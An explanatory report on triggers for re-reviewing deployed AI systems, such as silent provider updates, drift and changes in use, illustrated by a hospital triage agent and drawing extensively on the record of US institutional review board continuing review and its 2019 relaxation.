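# When deployed AI systems should be re-reviewed after initial approval

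## Approval, re-review and what can set it off

Before an organisation starts using an AI system, someone usually decides that it is good enough for the job, based on evidence such as test scores or pilot results. The approver may be a hospital committee, the company that built the system or sometimes a regulator. The system may then run for years while its supplier changes it and its users find new uses for it. A re-review is a later decision on whether the system may stay in use and on what conditions.

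Nobody has settled what should trigger a re-review. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, held workshops on deployed AI systems with about 200 outside experts. Participants asked how often to re-evaluate systems and whether to do so on set dates or in response to events. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists both as open questions, along with a third from the literature, "What criteria should trigger a re-evaluation?"

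### How an approval goes out of date

In December 2026, Duke Cancer Institute was extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina locations. Nurses on the line sort callers by how urgently they need care. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. That reduction is large and a reasonable basis for expanding, but it was measured with the pilot's callers and the software as it was then.

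Suppose the agent runs on a language model that an outside company hosts, and the hospital sends each request to the company's servers. The company is then the provider, which develops or supplies the system, and the hospital is the deployer, which puts it to use. Duke's health innovation institute, DIHI, planned this kind of arrangement when it designed an intake tool for new oncology patients around OpenAI's GPT-4. The tool was meant to summarise each case, indicating its specialty and clinical urgency.

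A year after approval, the hospital may be running a different system even though it has changed nothing itself. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) describes how providers can retrain a hosted model, replace the filters that screen its answers, rewrite its standing instructions or route requests to another model. The name that customers use can stay the same. For example, the identifier "deepseek-chat", from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has stayed available since May 2024 while the model behind it has moved through several versions. A name like this is an alias, while a snapshot is one fixed version. If a hospital tests a snapshot and then connects its phone line to an alias, its evidence is about the snapshot, but its patients are talking to whichever version the provider is currently running under the alias. Abraham and Bucknall call a change in behaviour a silent update when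 the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and a date.

A deployed system's surroundings also change. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists three ways this happens: the data reaching the system shift, people change their behaviour in response to its outputs, and unintended uses emerge. Drift is the usual word for gradual change of this kind in a system's inputs, users or performance.

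A European university hospital shows fairly clearly how use can change after a pilot, because it ran its assistant on its own servers, where no outside provider could swap the model. Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, described a one-month pilot in which 28 physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. The hospital then opened it to everyone, and over five months 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations. That is about 17 conversations per physician in the pilot month and about three per user per month afterwards. The later figure is rough, since not everyone will have joined at the start, but the pilot seems to have drawn unusually keen users. The tasks stayed much the same, but the volume of feedback fell, and Yuksel concluded that routine use makes people less likely to report voluntarily. The hospital was therefore getting less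 feedback per user when far more people were using the assistant.

In such a sequence, the system stays in use because its initial approval had no end date, and nobody ever decides that it may continue as it now is and as people now use it.

### Monitoring, triggers and the steps of a re-review

Initial approval is the decision by a developer, deployer or regulator that a system may go into use on the evidence then available. It helps to state exactly what the decision covers. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a proposal for licensed outside assessors, argues that a finding should apply to a defined AI-enabled service, not to a developer, model family or brand. For the triage line, the service would be a specific agent, on a specific model version, answering oncology patients under specific rules for handing calls to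 a nurse. If the approval said only "we use GPT-4", the service could change in almost any way and still fit the description.

Monitoring is the routine collection of signals from a system in use, such as error rates, complaints and the number of calls that nurses have to rescue. It can prompt a re-review but doesn't require one. A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that obliges someone to start a re-review. If a dashboard tracks accuracy, for example, the trigger could be a rule that the chief nurse must reopen the approval once accuracy drops five points below the pilot's figure. The rule is useful mainly because it makes the re-review mandatory, since a busy hospital can watch accuracy fall for a long time without acting.

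Once a trigger fires, someone with the power to act has to be told. This step is easy to leave out of a plan. One participant in the workshops that Rao and colleagues summarised asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) rejects the idea of validation as a one-time certificate and pairs its triggers for revalidation with the authority to suspend use.

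The reviewer then sets the scope. In a narrow re-review, the reviewer tests only what has changed, for example by running the new model version on a set of recorded calls. In a wide one, the reviewer reconsiders whether the whole service is worth its risks. Narrow reviews cost less, but a service can pass each of them and still become very different from what the hospital approved.

The next step is to gather evidence, some from new tests of the current version and some from records of actual use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* draws attention to who gets selected or excluded, when staff override the system, and whether failures cluster in particular groups, none of which a benchmark score would show.

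At the end, the reviewer decides whether to continue, restrict, suspend or withdraw the system. Duke could let the agent carry on, limit it to booking appointments, switch it off while engineers investigate, or end the service. Restricting the agent creates another system that nobody has tested, so it is not necessarily the safe middle option. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, holds as a principle that every intervention is a new claim. Anyone who adds human review or narrows an agent's permissions is making a claim about how the system will now behave, and that claim needs its own evidence.

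### Five triggers

A calendar trigger fires on a set date, regardless of what has happened since the last review, and leads to a scheduled review. A modification trigger fires when the provider or deployer changes the system. A capability trigger fires when the system turns out to have an ability that it lacked, or that nobody knew about, at approval. An incident trigger fires when the system causes or nearly causes harm. A use trigger fires when the people, purposes or numbers involved no longer match those assumed at approval.

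Modification and capability should be kept separate, because people use "capability change" to mean both what the provider altered and what the system can now do. The two often go together, as when a provider ships a stronger model. But a provider can also replace a safety filter without changing the model, so that the system answers questions it used to refuse but is no more capable. A system can also gain new powers when the model's maker has altered nothing, as when a hospital connects its voice agent to the prescription system. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose separate triggers for capability, for drift in behaviour and for changes to components. Some developers also publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards are needed. Because these thresholds concern measured ability, a system can go through many modifications without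 reaching one.

The difficulty with modifications is usually deciding which ones should trigger a re-review. A material change is one large enough that the evidence behind the approval may no longer hold. Abraham and Bucknall point out that governance frameworks rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining when a change requires disclosure or re-evaluation.

### Two errors and a delay

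A trigger can fire when nothing is wrong, or fail to fire when something is. A needless review takes up staff time, and reviewers who have found nothing in twenty files may read the next one less carefully. A missed review lets the problem continue. Making a trigger more sensitive reduces missed problems but leads to more needless reviews. If the triage line's rule fires at a one-point drop in accuracy, the hospital will reopen the file over ordinary noise, but if it waits for a fifteen-point drop, callers will be harmed before the review starts.

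Re-review rules can miss problems even when their numerical thresholds are well chosen. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), which concerns AI that developers use inside their own companies, describes changes that each look minor but together shift what a system can do. If the company judges each change immaterial on its own, none of them triggers a reassessment. Event-based review follows real changes instead of dates, but it leaves someone with discretion over what counts as an event.

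Even a trigger that fires correctly may fire late, and people go on using the system between the moment a problem starts and the moment someone discovers it. An agent that handles 1,000 calls a day and begins to misjudge one in 200 would misdirect five callers a day, or about 150 a month. If the annual review took place the day before the fault appeared, the fault would go undetected for a year unless something else revealed it. An incident trigger would fire sooner, but only if someone connects a patient's bad outcome with a phone call and reports it. The falling feedback Yuksel describes is a reason to doubt that they will.

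### The precedent: continuing review of research on people

The best-documented system of re-review covers research on human subjects. In the United States, a committee called an institutional review board (IRB) must approve such research before it starts if the federal health department funds it or the Food and Drug Administration regulates the product under test. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) traces the boards to abuses and disasters that included the experiments exposed at Nuremberg, the thalidomide births and the administration of cancer cells to chronically ill patients at a New York hospital. In 1966 the physician Henry Beecher published 22 cases of highly questionable research from medical schools and hospitals. In 1972 the press revealed that the US Public Health Service had for four decades withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis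 in Tuskegee, Alabama, to study the disease. A chronology from Missouri Western State University shows how that exposure led to Senate hearings and then to the National Research Act of 1974. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published its basic regulations on 30 May 1974, six weeks before the Act became law, according to the dates in its *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978).

An IRB has at least five members. One must have mainly scientific interests, one mainly nonscientific interests, and one no other tie to the institution. The members read the research plan, the consent form and any advertisements for volunteers. They ask whether the expected benefits warrant the risks, whether the form explains those risks clearly, and whether the choice of subjects is fair.

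How closely review boards examine research depends on its risk. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* (Walch-Patterson, 2020) describes three levels under the older rules. Exempt research, such as many surveys and reviews of medical records, was not subject to the regulations and needed no repeat review. Expedited review covered listed kinds of research that posed no more than minimal risk, and the board's chair or an experienced member could handle it alone. Everything else went to the full board at a convened meeting. Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm or discomfort are no greater than what people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations.

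A minimal-risk study could need full board review because of a single procedure. In its 2010 guidance on repeat review, the US Department of Health and Human Services described a hypothetical study of urban pollution in healthy adults, with monthly surveys, yearly breathing tests and one chest X-ray after five years. The study posed only minimal risk, but its initial review had to go to the full board because no expedited category available at that stage allowed X-rays.

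Approval expired for both expedited and full-board research. The regulation required continuing review, a repeat review of research the IRB had already approved, at intervals "appropriate to the degree of risk, but not less than once per ...". The federal office then in charge of the boards quoted this requirement in a letter to institutions across the country, *Continuing Review* (1995), and added that the review must be "substantive and meaningful". An IRB could set a shorter interval if, for instance, the risks were uncertain, the subjects vulnerable or the investigators inexperienced. It could also base the timing on the number of subjects enrolled, which is effectively a use trigger. For a high-risk trial, HHS suggested a review after six months or after five subjects had enrolled, whichever came first.

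At each repeat review, the board could re-approve the study, require changes or refuse to let it continue. It started from the presumption that the study still met the original criteria and looked for new information that would change that judgement. It could also suspend or terminate a study at any time for unexpected serious harm. If the board did not finish a repeat review in time, the approval lapsed with no grace period, and research on the subjects had to stop, except where stopping would be worse for those already enrolled.

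Studies could also return to the IRB before their annual review. Investigators needed the board's agreement before changing an approved study, unless the change removed an immediate hazard, and boards also reviewed reports of unanticipated problems. HHS nevertheless held that examining a change or a problem did not count as continuing review "of the project as a whole". The annual review existed to consider these changes and problems together. Research oversight therefore already had versions of four of the five triggers for AI. Only capability lacks an obvious counterpart, because a study's procedures, such as a blood test, do not become more powerful partway through.

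The system is also large and old enough to have left a record. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, put the number of US-based boards under HHS oversight at about 2,300. Inspectors and researchers have studied what the repeat reviews achieved, and some of their findings are unflattering. Since January 2019, revised rules have kept yearly review as the general requirement but dropped it for research eligible for expedited review, unless the IRB decides otherwise. Few safeguards of this kind offer evidence both from decades of mandatory scheduled review and from the years after regulators relaxed the requirement.

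## What annual review of human research finds, misses and costs

### From the form to the vote

An annual review starts when the investigator, the researcher in charge of the study, sends the IRB a status report before the approval expires. The report gives the number of people enrolled so far, describes any adverse events (harm to subjects during the study, whether or not the research caused it) and notes who has withdrawn or complained. The investigator also includes any new information about risks and a copy of the current consent form. The IRB may send a reminder, but the investigator is responsible for meeting the deadline.

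The board then compares the report with what it approved. Suppose it allowed a surgeon to implant an experimental device in 75 people. A careful reviewer would check whether enrolment has exceeded 75, whether complications are worse than those described in the consent form, and whether a better treatment has appeared that makes the trial hard to justify.

Few people read a study's file closely. At many busy boards, one or two primary reviewers study it before the meeting and the other members rely on their conclusions. GAO's *Scientific Research* (1996) found that at some institutional review boards (IRBs), administrative staff with no scientific expertise handled the forms and checked only that the investigator had filled them in. When a study needs the full board, a majority of members must attend the vote, including at least one nonscientist.

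Almost everything an IRB knows at annual review comes from the investigator. The board has the authority to observe a consent interview or the research itself, or to send someone else to do so, but boards seldom used this authority. The GAO found that, with rare exceptions, they did not verify what investigators told them.

### The 1998 inquiry

The HHS Office of Inspector General examined continuing review in 1998. Its staff spoke to representatives of about 75 IRBs, visited IRBs at six academic health centres, sat in on board meetings and accompanied inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They did not audit IRBs or investigate particular studies, so the inquiry is good evidence of how boards spent their time but much weaker evidence of how many subjects came to harm as a result. It also leaned towards large institutions. The six centres alone held more than 11% of the Public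 Health Service money then going to outside research on human subjects, and a small hospital's board may well have had less to review.

At one meeting, the board approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour session, relying on earlier work by a primary reviewer and staff. The inspectors thought this was fairly common. Meetings at the centres they visited typically lasted about two and a half hours and covered, on average, 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 adverse-event reports. Discussing all 91 items would have left about 100 seconds for each. These figures don't list annual reviews separately. Members gave most of their attention to new proposals, the number of which had grown by an average of 42% in five years.

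Many board members also considered an annual review unproductive unless serious problems had already come to light, and some thought it was the staff's job. The 1995 federal letter made boards pay more attention to annual reviews, but mostly to whether they had followed the procedure.

Adverse-event reports arrived between the annual reviews, and some boards received far too many. One IRB received about 200 a month, because companies running large trials reported anything doubtful to protect themselves from liability. The reports seldom gave the number of patients enrolled across all of a trial's sites, so the board could not work out a rate. Three heart attacks would be alarming among 30 patients but might be expected among 3,000. An official at another IRB counted 53 reports over two meetings, none of which led to any change. The inspectors heard much the same from other boards. When a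 report did have an effect, it was usually a new description of the risks in the consent form.

Fifty-three is a small number of reports from which to conclude that the reports contained nothing important. If one report in 50 called for a change, the board never missed one, and the reports were independent, the chance of seeing no changes in 53 reports would still be about 34% (0.98^53). At the IRB that received 200 reports a month, the same rate would mean about four important ones a month. A board with a few seconds for each report would probably miss some of them. A hospital would be in a similar position if it reviewed its AI triage line from a stack of complaints without knowing how many calls the agent had handled.

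Other people had the figures that the IRBs lacked. Many large trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who analyse the results during the trial. Trial groups funded by the National Cancer Institute also had to audit each participating site at least once every 36 months. But the boards and auditors reported to sponsors and investigators, and their findings rarely reached the IRBs. One IRB at a large academic centre had begun routinely asking sponsors for the monitoring boards' data, and no sponsor had refused. The inspectors knew of no other IRB that had done this with similar success. Some IRB officials learned from the press that the FDA had acted against one of their own investigators.

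The inspectors called weak continuing review a serious national issue but said they were not alleging widespread abuse. In a later follow-up, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Protecting Subjects*, they reported minimal progress. Many IRBs still gave continuing review low priority and knew little about how researchers sought consent and carried out their studies. A few years later, *Monitoring and oversight in critical care research* (2004) similarly described ethics review as overwhelmingly a reading of the protocol, or research plan, before the work begins.

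### What people found when they left the committee room

The inspector general's office had already published case studies, in 1995, of trials involving four experimental medical devices. Its staff found reason for concern at 11 of the 20 sites they visited. In one case researchers had implanted a device in three times the approved number of people. In another they had started work without making the consent form changes the IRB had required. One project had continued for six weeks after the IRB suspended it. The four devices were not a random sample of medical research, so 11 in 20 is not an estimate of the general failure rate. But IRBs had approved all of these studies, and the paperwork had not revealed the problems.

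The GAO gives the figures for what appears to be the first of these cases. A surgeon told the IRB that 37 people had received the device, but the federal team found that the surgeon and colleagues had implanted it in 258. The approved limit was 75. The board could have spent an hour on the surgeon's report and still approved it, because 37 is well below the limit. To discover the excess, someone had to go and count the implants. An annual review of an AI system would have the same weakness if it relied on the deployer's own summary, and a longer meeting would not fix it.

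FDA inspectors compared study records with what researchers had reported, and they too found problems that no investigator would report on a form. The GAO read 69 of the deficiency letters the FDA sent to drug researchers between 1980 and 1995. The letters described forged signatures on consent forms, data invented to make people eligible for a study, and unreported adverse reactions, including a death. Most violations found in routine inspections were much less serious, and about half concerned the adequacy of consent forms. The FDA made its routine visits after a trial had ended, so an inspection might protect the drug's future users but came too late to protect the people in the trial.

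Visits to the review boards could be just as revealing. GAO staff accompanied federal overseers to a major research university whose written commitments the overseers had already reviewed. On site, the overseers learned details about how the IRB worked and whom it reported to that were not in the documents. As a result, they temporarily suspended the research under one of the university's two IRBs. Such visits were rare, and the overseers' office made 15 of them in the five years before April 1995, while completing 202 investigations.

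In Canada, a scandal prompted interest in closer checks on research. The Hôpital Saint-Luc in Montreal had supplied falsified data to a large US-based breast cancer project. Weijer, Shapiro and colleagues (1995), in *Monitoring Clinical Research*, argued that institutions should monitor research after approving it. They treated annual review as only one of four kinds of monitoring, alongside checks on consent, on whether researchers kept to the protocol and on data integrity.

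St. Mary's, a 313-bed community hospital in the same city, began checking consent in 1997. Over about three years, its part-time monitoring assistants looked for the consent forms of 188 people in 33 studies and could examine 158. Six of those forms differed from the version the ethics committee had approved. Four people had joined on verbal consent alone before the committee approved their study. Two others were outside the approved age range. The study's funder had agreed to a new range, but nobody had told the committee.

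The assistants also tried to interview 17 subjects or family members from six drug trials. One person did not know enough English or French to be interviewed, although the consent form was in one of those languages. Of the other 16, three barely understood which treatments were experimental and which were ordinary care. Three said the same investigator was unapproachable.

The numbers are small, and investigators could suggest leaving out some subjects, such as those who were too ill. Most of the faults in the consent forms looked like oversights rather than misconduct. The interviews are still useful because they show that even honest self-reporting can miss problems. The surgeon must have known, or could easily have found out, that 37 was wrong, but an investigator may not realize that a patient has misunderstood the trial, and so may be unable to report it.

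Site visits are now an accepted part of oversight, though boards use them unevenly. For its 2023 report on IRBs, the GAO questioned 11 organisations that run them, too few to represent the whole field. Ten said they would visit a study, or ask the institution's compliance staff to, if they had a specific concern such as a complaint. Routine visits were less common. Four of the five organisations attached to a hospital, university or similar institution made them or had compliance staff do so, compared with two of the six independent ones.

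None of those four made routine visits when reviewing a study for another institution. Since 2020, federal rules have required most HHS-supported studies that span several institutions to use a single IRB, so reviewers are now more likely to oversee work at sites they never visit.

### Reviews that did not happen on time

Some boards failed to carry out annual reviews. Between October 1998 and June 2002, federal overseers sent 269 compliance letters to 155 institutions. *Common compliance problems* (2004) reports that about a tenth of the citations in these letters concerned continuing review, and that half of those were for not doing it at least once a year. Continuing review was a problem at 45% of the institutions. The overseers often wrote because they had received a complaint or a report of a problem, so the percentage for research institutions in general was probably lower.

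The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national network of hospitals, has better data because its compliance officers had to check every active human-research protocol at least once every three years, whether or not anyone suspected a problem. In *Lapse in Institutional Review Board Continuing Review Approval*, Tsan and Nguyen (2015) analysed the results for 2010 to 2013 and found that, each year, approval had lapsed for 6% to 7% of the protocols that needed continuing review.

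Nearly all investigators stopped work when their approval lapsed. Fewer than 0.2% continued without permission, not counting work the IRB allowed for the sake of people already enrolled. That figure may be a share of all protocols that needed review, not just those that lapsed, in which case up to about one lapse in 30 led to unauthorised work. Even then, the expiry date usually stopped research, but it did so without any evidence that something was wrong, and some of those studies must have been safe.

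The lapses were concentrated in a minority of hospitals. In an average year about 60% of hospitals had none, while about 20% had lapse rates above 10%. Ten hospitals exceeded 10% in at least three of the four years. Tsan and Nguyen found no significant effect from the size of a hospital's research programme or from whether it used its own IRB or a university's.

The overall rate did not improve either, even though the VA sent every facility its results each year. But the share of research staff without a current document setting out which duties they could perform fell from 7.65% in 2010 to 0.65% in 2013, and lapses in required training fell from 5.86% to 1.64%. Continuing review may be harder to fix because an investigator and a committee must both act before the same deadline. The audits also looked back up to three years, which would delay any sign of improvement, but Tsan and Nguyen doubted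 that this could explain four years without improvement.

Remedial plans seem to have reduced lapses at the worst facilities. In 2013, ten facilities whose lapse rates had been above the VA average for three years running adopted such plans. *Improving Compliance With Institutional Review Board Continuing Review Requirements* (2019) reports that 70% of them kept a significant improvement through 2018. Ten other facilities, which had been above average in two of the three years, adopted no plan, and none of them improved. The plans were not assigned at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But if lapse rates had simply drifted back towards the average, some of the comparison group should have improved too.

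All of these figures measure whether reviews were completed on time. A facility can have no lapses because its board reads every file carefully or because its staff are good at getting approvals through before the deadline.

### The cost in time and money

The cost of annual review is hard to separate from the cost of running an IRB because salaries, office space, computer systems and training serve both initial and continuing review. In *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, Bloss, Nebeker and colleagues (2016) added the hours researchers spend preparing submissions, the effort subjects put into reading long consent forms, and the harm to public health when a board delays useful research without good reason. The 11 researchers and IRB professionals at their workshop gave no figures for any of these and were still asking how to collect them. In 2001, Weijer had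 called for guidelines on how much continuing review to do and how much it could acceptably cost.

At St. Mary's, a small institution, the ethics committee met every month for about two hours. In an average year it approved 22 new studies and reviewed 46 existing ones. Annual reviews made up two-thirds of these decisions, but nobody recorded how much of the roughly 24 hours of meetings they took. At five minutes each, they would have taken just under four hours a year. At 15 minutes each, they would have taken eleven and a half hours, or nearly half of the meeting time. The 1998 inquiry suggests that busy American boards spent closer to five minutes on each review, and perhaps less. Neither estimate includes time spent filling in and checking forms.

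The hospital did record the time and money its extra checks took. Monitoring enrolment logs and auditing consent forms took three to five hours per study, or 99 to 165 hours for the 33 studies it audited over roughly three years. Writing reports for the committee took additional time. The programme's budget was at most $5,000 a year, funded by the hospital's charges on research grants and contracts. Most investigators who answered a survey considered the monitoring useful but did not want their grants to pay for it.

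The checks took three to five hours, much longer than a board typically spent on an annual review, but they found unapproved consent forms and people enrolled too early. It would make sense to spend that time on a sample of the riskier studies, roughly as St. Mary's did with its interviews. Large trials may need much more time. An auditor who checks medical data needs training for each protocol, which is partly why the hospital decided against that kind of monitoring.

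Published fees don't isolate the cost of continuing review. According to the GAO's 2023 report, accreditation costs a research programme between about $13,000 and $91,000 at first, depending on how many active studies it oversees, and between about $6,000 and $28,000 a year afterwards. Those fees pay for outsiders to examine the whole programme, not just continuing review. Institutions record no expense for the time of unpaid board members, even though doctors can't see patients while they attend board meetings.

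The most important drawback of annual review is probably the time it takes, because boards have so little. Some IRB members told the HHS Office of Inspector General that annual reviews were making busy colleagues less willing to volunteer. The office also found that boards had little time to teach researchers about protecting subjects. Spending ten minutes on the annual review of a harmless survey can leave people less safe overall if the board would otherwise have spent that time on a risky drug trial.

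### Why a review may change nothing

None of these inquiries counted how many annual reviews led to a change in the study, but approval generally seems to have been quick. This may be because the studies were safe. IRBs had already examined them once, and most researchers presumably kept to what they had agreed. The device trials and the audits at St. Mary's show that some approved studies were not in good order. They don't show what proportion, because nobody inspected a random sample of studies that had passed annual review.

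There is much better evidence that the reviews were shallow. Boards read the files in a hurry, as the 1998 inquiry showed, and the files left out things the boards needed to know, as the surgeon's report did. An IRB could correct the first fault by hiring staff or reviewing fewer studies, but the second would remain until someone outside the research team checked the facts.

Federal inspections of IRBs suggest that the depth of a check can greatly affect what it finds. FDA inspectors read up to three studies per visit, and only 4% of their inspections between 2010 and 2021 ended in the most serious finding. The HHS office that oversees IRBs sent teams of eight to ten people, who read 30 to 50 studies and watched the board at work. It found violations in about half of its 29 routine inspections. The comparison is rough, because the FDA figure excludes less serious violations and the two agencies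 chose different institutions to inspect. Still, it would be unwise to take reassurance from a low rate of findings without knowing how thorough the inspections were.

Deterrence is the hardest explanation to test, because an effective deterrent and a needless review of a safe study both leave a file with nothing to report. Investigators who expect a review may keep better records and stay within their limits. FDA officials, researchers and drug company representatives told the GAO in the 1990s that FDA oversight had this effect, and the GAO credited IRBs with deterring abuse. It also acknowledged that little data existed on whether the rules worked.

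The VA data offer a little support for deterrence. Nearly every investigator stopped research when approval expired, so the deadline clearly influenced what people did. But VA investigators also knew that an auditor would examine their protocols within three years, which may have influenced them more than the annual form. Having to report to an IRB evidently did not deter the surgeon with 258 implants.

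An annual review may also change little because problems have already been dealt with. If a monitoring board recommended stopping a dangerous trial in March, or the IRB approved a safer dose as an amendment in June, there may be nothing left to fix at the review in December. This seems quite likely for large drug trials with their own experts and auditors, and much less likely for small studies that only the IRB reviews.

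Nobody has measured how well IRBs protect people, partly because, according to the GAO's 2023 report, researchers have no validated measure of protection and an IRB is only one of several bodies that share the task. Counting the changes that a board requests is a poor substitute, because a board can request many changes without weighing a study's risks against its benefits. Bloss and colleagues cite a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 protocol reviews by 20 IRB panels. The panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits.

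Some experts have suggested giving boards mock protocols to see whether they notice the ethical problems. In 2009 the GAO reported on an undercover test in which one of three independent IRBs approved a study of a medical device that did not exist. That tested initial review, but the method would also suit annual review. To test how carefully members read, an examiner could send a board a status report with enrolment well over the limit. A second report could give a false but acceptable number to test whether the board verifies what it is told.

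In 1998 the inspector general recommended work on performance measures. Twenty-five years later, after the GAO raised the matter again, the HHS office that oversees IRBs asked the department's advisory committee on research protections how to measure their effectiveness. The committee recommended priorities for further work (SACHRP, 2023). Mock reports could help show whether reviews are shallow, and random audits could show how many approved studies are being run properly. To measure deterrence, researchers would need to compare studies that face annual review with similar studies that do not, and until 2019 the federal rules exempted very few studies from annual review.

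## The decision to drop annual review for minimal-risk research, and what followed

### From the 2011 notice to the 2019 deadline

Annual review was required by the Common Rule, a policy on human-subjects research that HHS and 15 other federal departments and agencies adopted in 1991. The policy barely changed for the next quarter of a century. On 26 July 2011, HHS and the White House science office issued an advance notice, a step before any definite proposal, to ask for comments on how to protect research subjects better while reducing delay and paperwork. A formal proposal followed on 8 September 2015, and the final rule appeared in January 2017 (Federal Register, 2017).

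The departments argued that research had changed. Many investigators now analysed stored tissue or large sets of medical records without meeting a patient. The main danger in such work is the release of private information rather than injury, and the departments considered such a release potentially serious.

Federal agencies planned to apply the rule from 19 January 2018 but postponed it by six months in the week it was due, as The Scientist's *New Federal Policy for Human Research Subjects Delayed* reported. After a further delay, institutions had to comply from 21 January 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Some of the organisations that asked for more time wanted the parts that reduced their work to take effect on schedule, including the end of continuing review for many studies.

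### Which studies no longer need a yearly review

The rule released two main groups of studies from annual review: minimal-risk research on HHS's list for expedited review, and research that has finished its risky part. A cancer drug trial, for example, needs full-board approval and annual review while patients are taking the drug. The annual review stops once the researchers are only analysing data or collecting results from scans that are part of the patients' normal care. The rule also released certain exempt studies that need only a limited check by the board, mainly on privacy.

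IRBs once had to review these studies every year. They can still require continuing review for any of them, but must now record their reasons.

The departments made a similar change to the way boards judge risk. Reviewers used to have to find that a study on the expedited list was minimal risk. Under the new rule they presume that it is, and must give a written justification if they treat it as riskier. In both cases, the more cautious choice now takes more paperwork.

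HHS must also reconsider the expedited list at least every eight years, in consultation with the other departments, and invite public comment. Whole categories of research therefore still get scheduled review, though much less often. HHS could remove a kind of study from the list if it proved more dangerous than expected, but that would not help a board notice that a particular study had gone wrong.

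Investigators must still seek approval for changes and report unanticipated problems. In the terms used for AI systems, the departments removed the calendar trigger for low-risk studies but kept the modification and incident triggers.

Studies approved before 21 January 2019 stayed under the old rule unless their institution moved them to the new one, so many boards applied both rules for several years.

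### The arguments for and against

The 2015 proposal drew more than 2,100 public comments, mostly about research on stored biological samples. Only about 120 dealt with continuing review. Of those, roughly 95 supported dropping it for low-risk studies, 15 were opposed, and the rest were mixed. This support is weak evidence about safety, because the people who fill in and process the forms had the most reason to comment.

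Supporters said the change would relieve boards of administrative work without weakening the protection of subjects. This is easier to believe because many annual reviews were poor, and subjects lose little when a board stops doing hurried reviews. The change was also supposed to let boards and researchers concentrate on riskier studies, but a university could just as easily use the time saved to approve new studies faster or employ fewer staff.

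Opponents of dropping annual review valued it as a chance to reassess a study's benefits, risks and methods. They also thought it helped institutions find out whether researchers had changed a study without permission.

Suppose a psychologist has approval to survey 300 adults about their sleep. In the second year, a new research assistant starts asking about suicidal thoughts, and nobody realises that the board has to approve the new questions. The study may now need a plan for people in distress, but the board's records still describe a harmless survey. Under the old rule, the psychologist would have received a form within a year asking what had changed, but now the board won't hear about the new questions unless somebody remembers the duty to report them.

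An annual form helps most with this sort of forgetfulness. It helps much less when an investigator conceals a change, because boards rarely checked what investigators told them. The case for dropping annual review is therefore strongest where researchers know the reporting rules and follow them. An AI deployer that skipped scheduled reviews would also depend on people knowing and following its reporting rules.

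To guard against forgetfulness, the 2015 proposal would have required investigators to confirm each year that their research was still going on and that they had made no change that would bring continuing review back. Some supporters of ending annual review objected that the confirmation would cancel out the time saved. The departments removed the requirement but left institutions free to ask for something similar.

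### The official estimate of the savings

The departments started from an estimated 108,873 expedited continuing reviews a year. Other changes in the rule would eliminate about a quarter of these, leaving 81,546. The departments estimated that boards would discontinue half of the remainder, or 40,773 reviews, and continue the other half and record why. The even split looks like an assumption rather than a forecast based on data.

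They valued the time saved at $17.4 million a year, in 2015 dollars and averaged over ten years. They estimated costs of $4.8 million a year, almost all of it for the hour they expected a board member to spend justifying each review that continued. The net saving is $12.6 million a year, or about $309 for each review that boards discontinued.

The departments expected larger savings, $93.6 million a year, from widening the categories of exempt research, partly because exempt studies also avoid full initial review. They estimated that the wider exemptions would also end about 38,600 continuing reviews a year, nearly as many as the provision on continuing review would. That provision accounted for about 8% of the whole rule's estimated benefits of $223 million a year.

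The estimate includes no cost for problems that a review would have caught. The departments could have listed the opponents' concern under "nonquantified costs", but they entered "None". If one in every 1,000 discontinued reviews would have prevented harm worth more than about $309,000, the net saving would disappear. Nobody knows whether the true rate is that high.

### Early trials and the annual status report

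Before the federal rule changed, universities could already review research less often than once a year if the government neither funded nor regulated it. The University of Michigan began giving two-year approvals in 2007. This was a smaller change than the later federal one, because a two-year approval still ends in a scheduled review.

In 2015, after the federal proposal came out, Ohio State University staff replaced formal continuing review with a yearly administrative check, the annual status report, for research outside the federal rules. They extended the check in 2019 to new federally funded studies that qualified. *IRB Devises Efficient, Time-Saving Annual Review Process* (2020) describes how it works, based on interviews with Sandra Meadows and Erin Odor, who work in the university's research oversight office.

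The university's computer system first sorts studies between the two routes. FDA-regulated studies go to continuing review. For other studies, the sorting depends on factors such as who funds the study, when the board approved it, and whether an agreement with another institution requires continuing review. Staff then check the system's sorting, which was right more than 90% of the time.

The report is short. Investigators answer four questions about the status of the research, such as whether they are still recruiting, and give the number of people enrolled. They summarise progress and any interim findings. They also answer questions about amendments since the last review and about changes they have made but not reported. Asking about unreported changes might have been enough to reveal the new questions in the sleep study.

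About 80% of status reports arrived complete, and the system renewed those approvals automatically. Only 11% of continuing-review applications arrived complete, and most of the others had to go back to the investigator before the board could consider them. Staff spent an average of nine minutes screening a status report, compared with 30 minutes for the initial screen of a continuing-review application. The office approved 63% of status reports within five days, whereas some continuing reviews had taken weeks. The change saved staff about 11 hours a week in 2019.

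The gap between 80% and 11% is probably due partly to the short form having fewer boxes to miss, and partly to the studies that still needed continuing review, which included FDA-regulated trials with more to report. A complete form may still be inaccurate. Automatic renewal removes the chance that a reader will notice an odd answer, although staff did go back to investigators when they saw inconsistencies.

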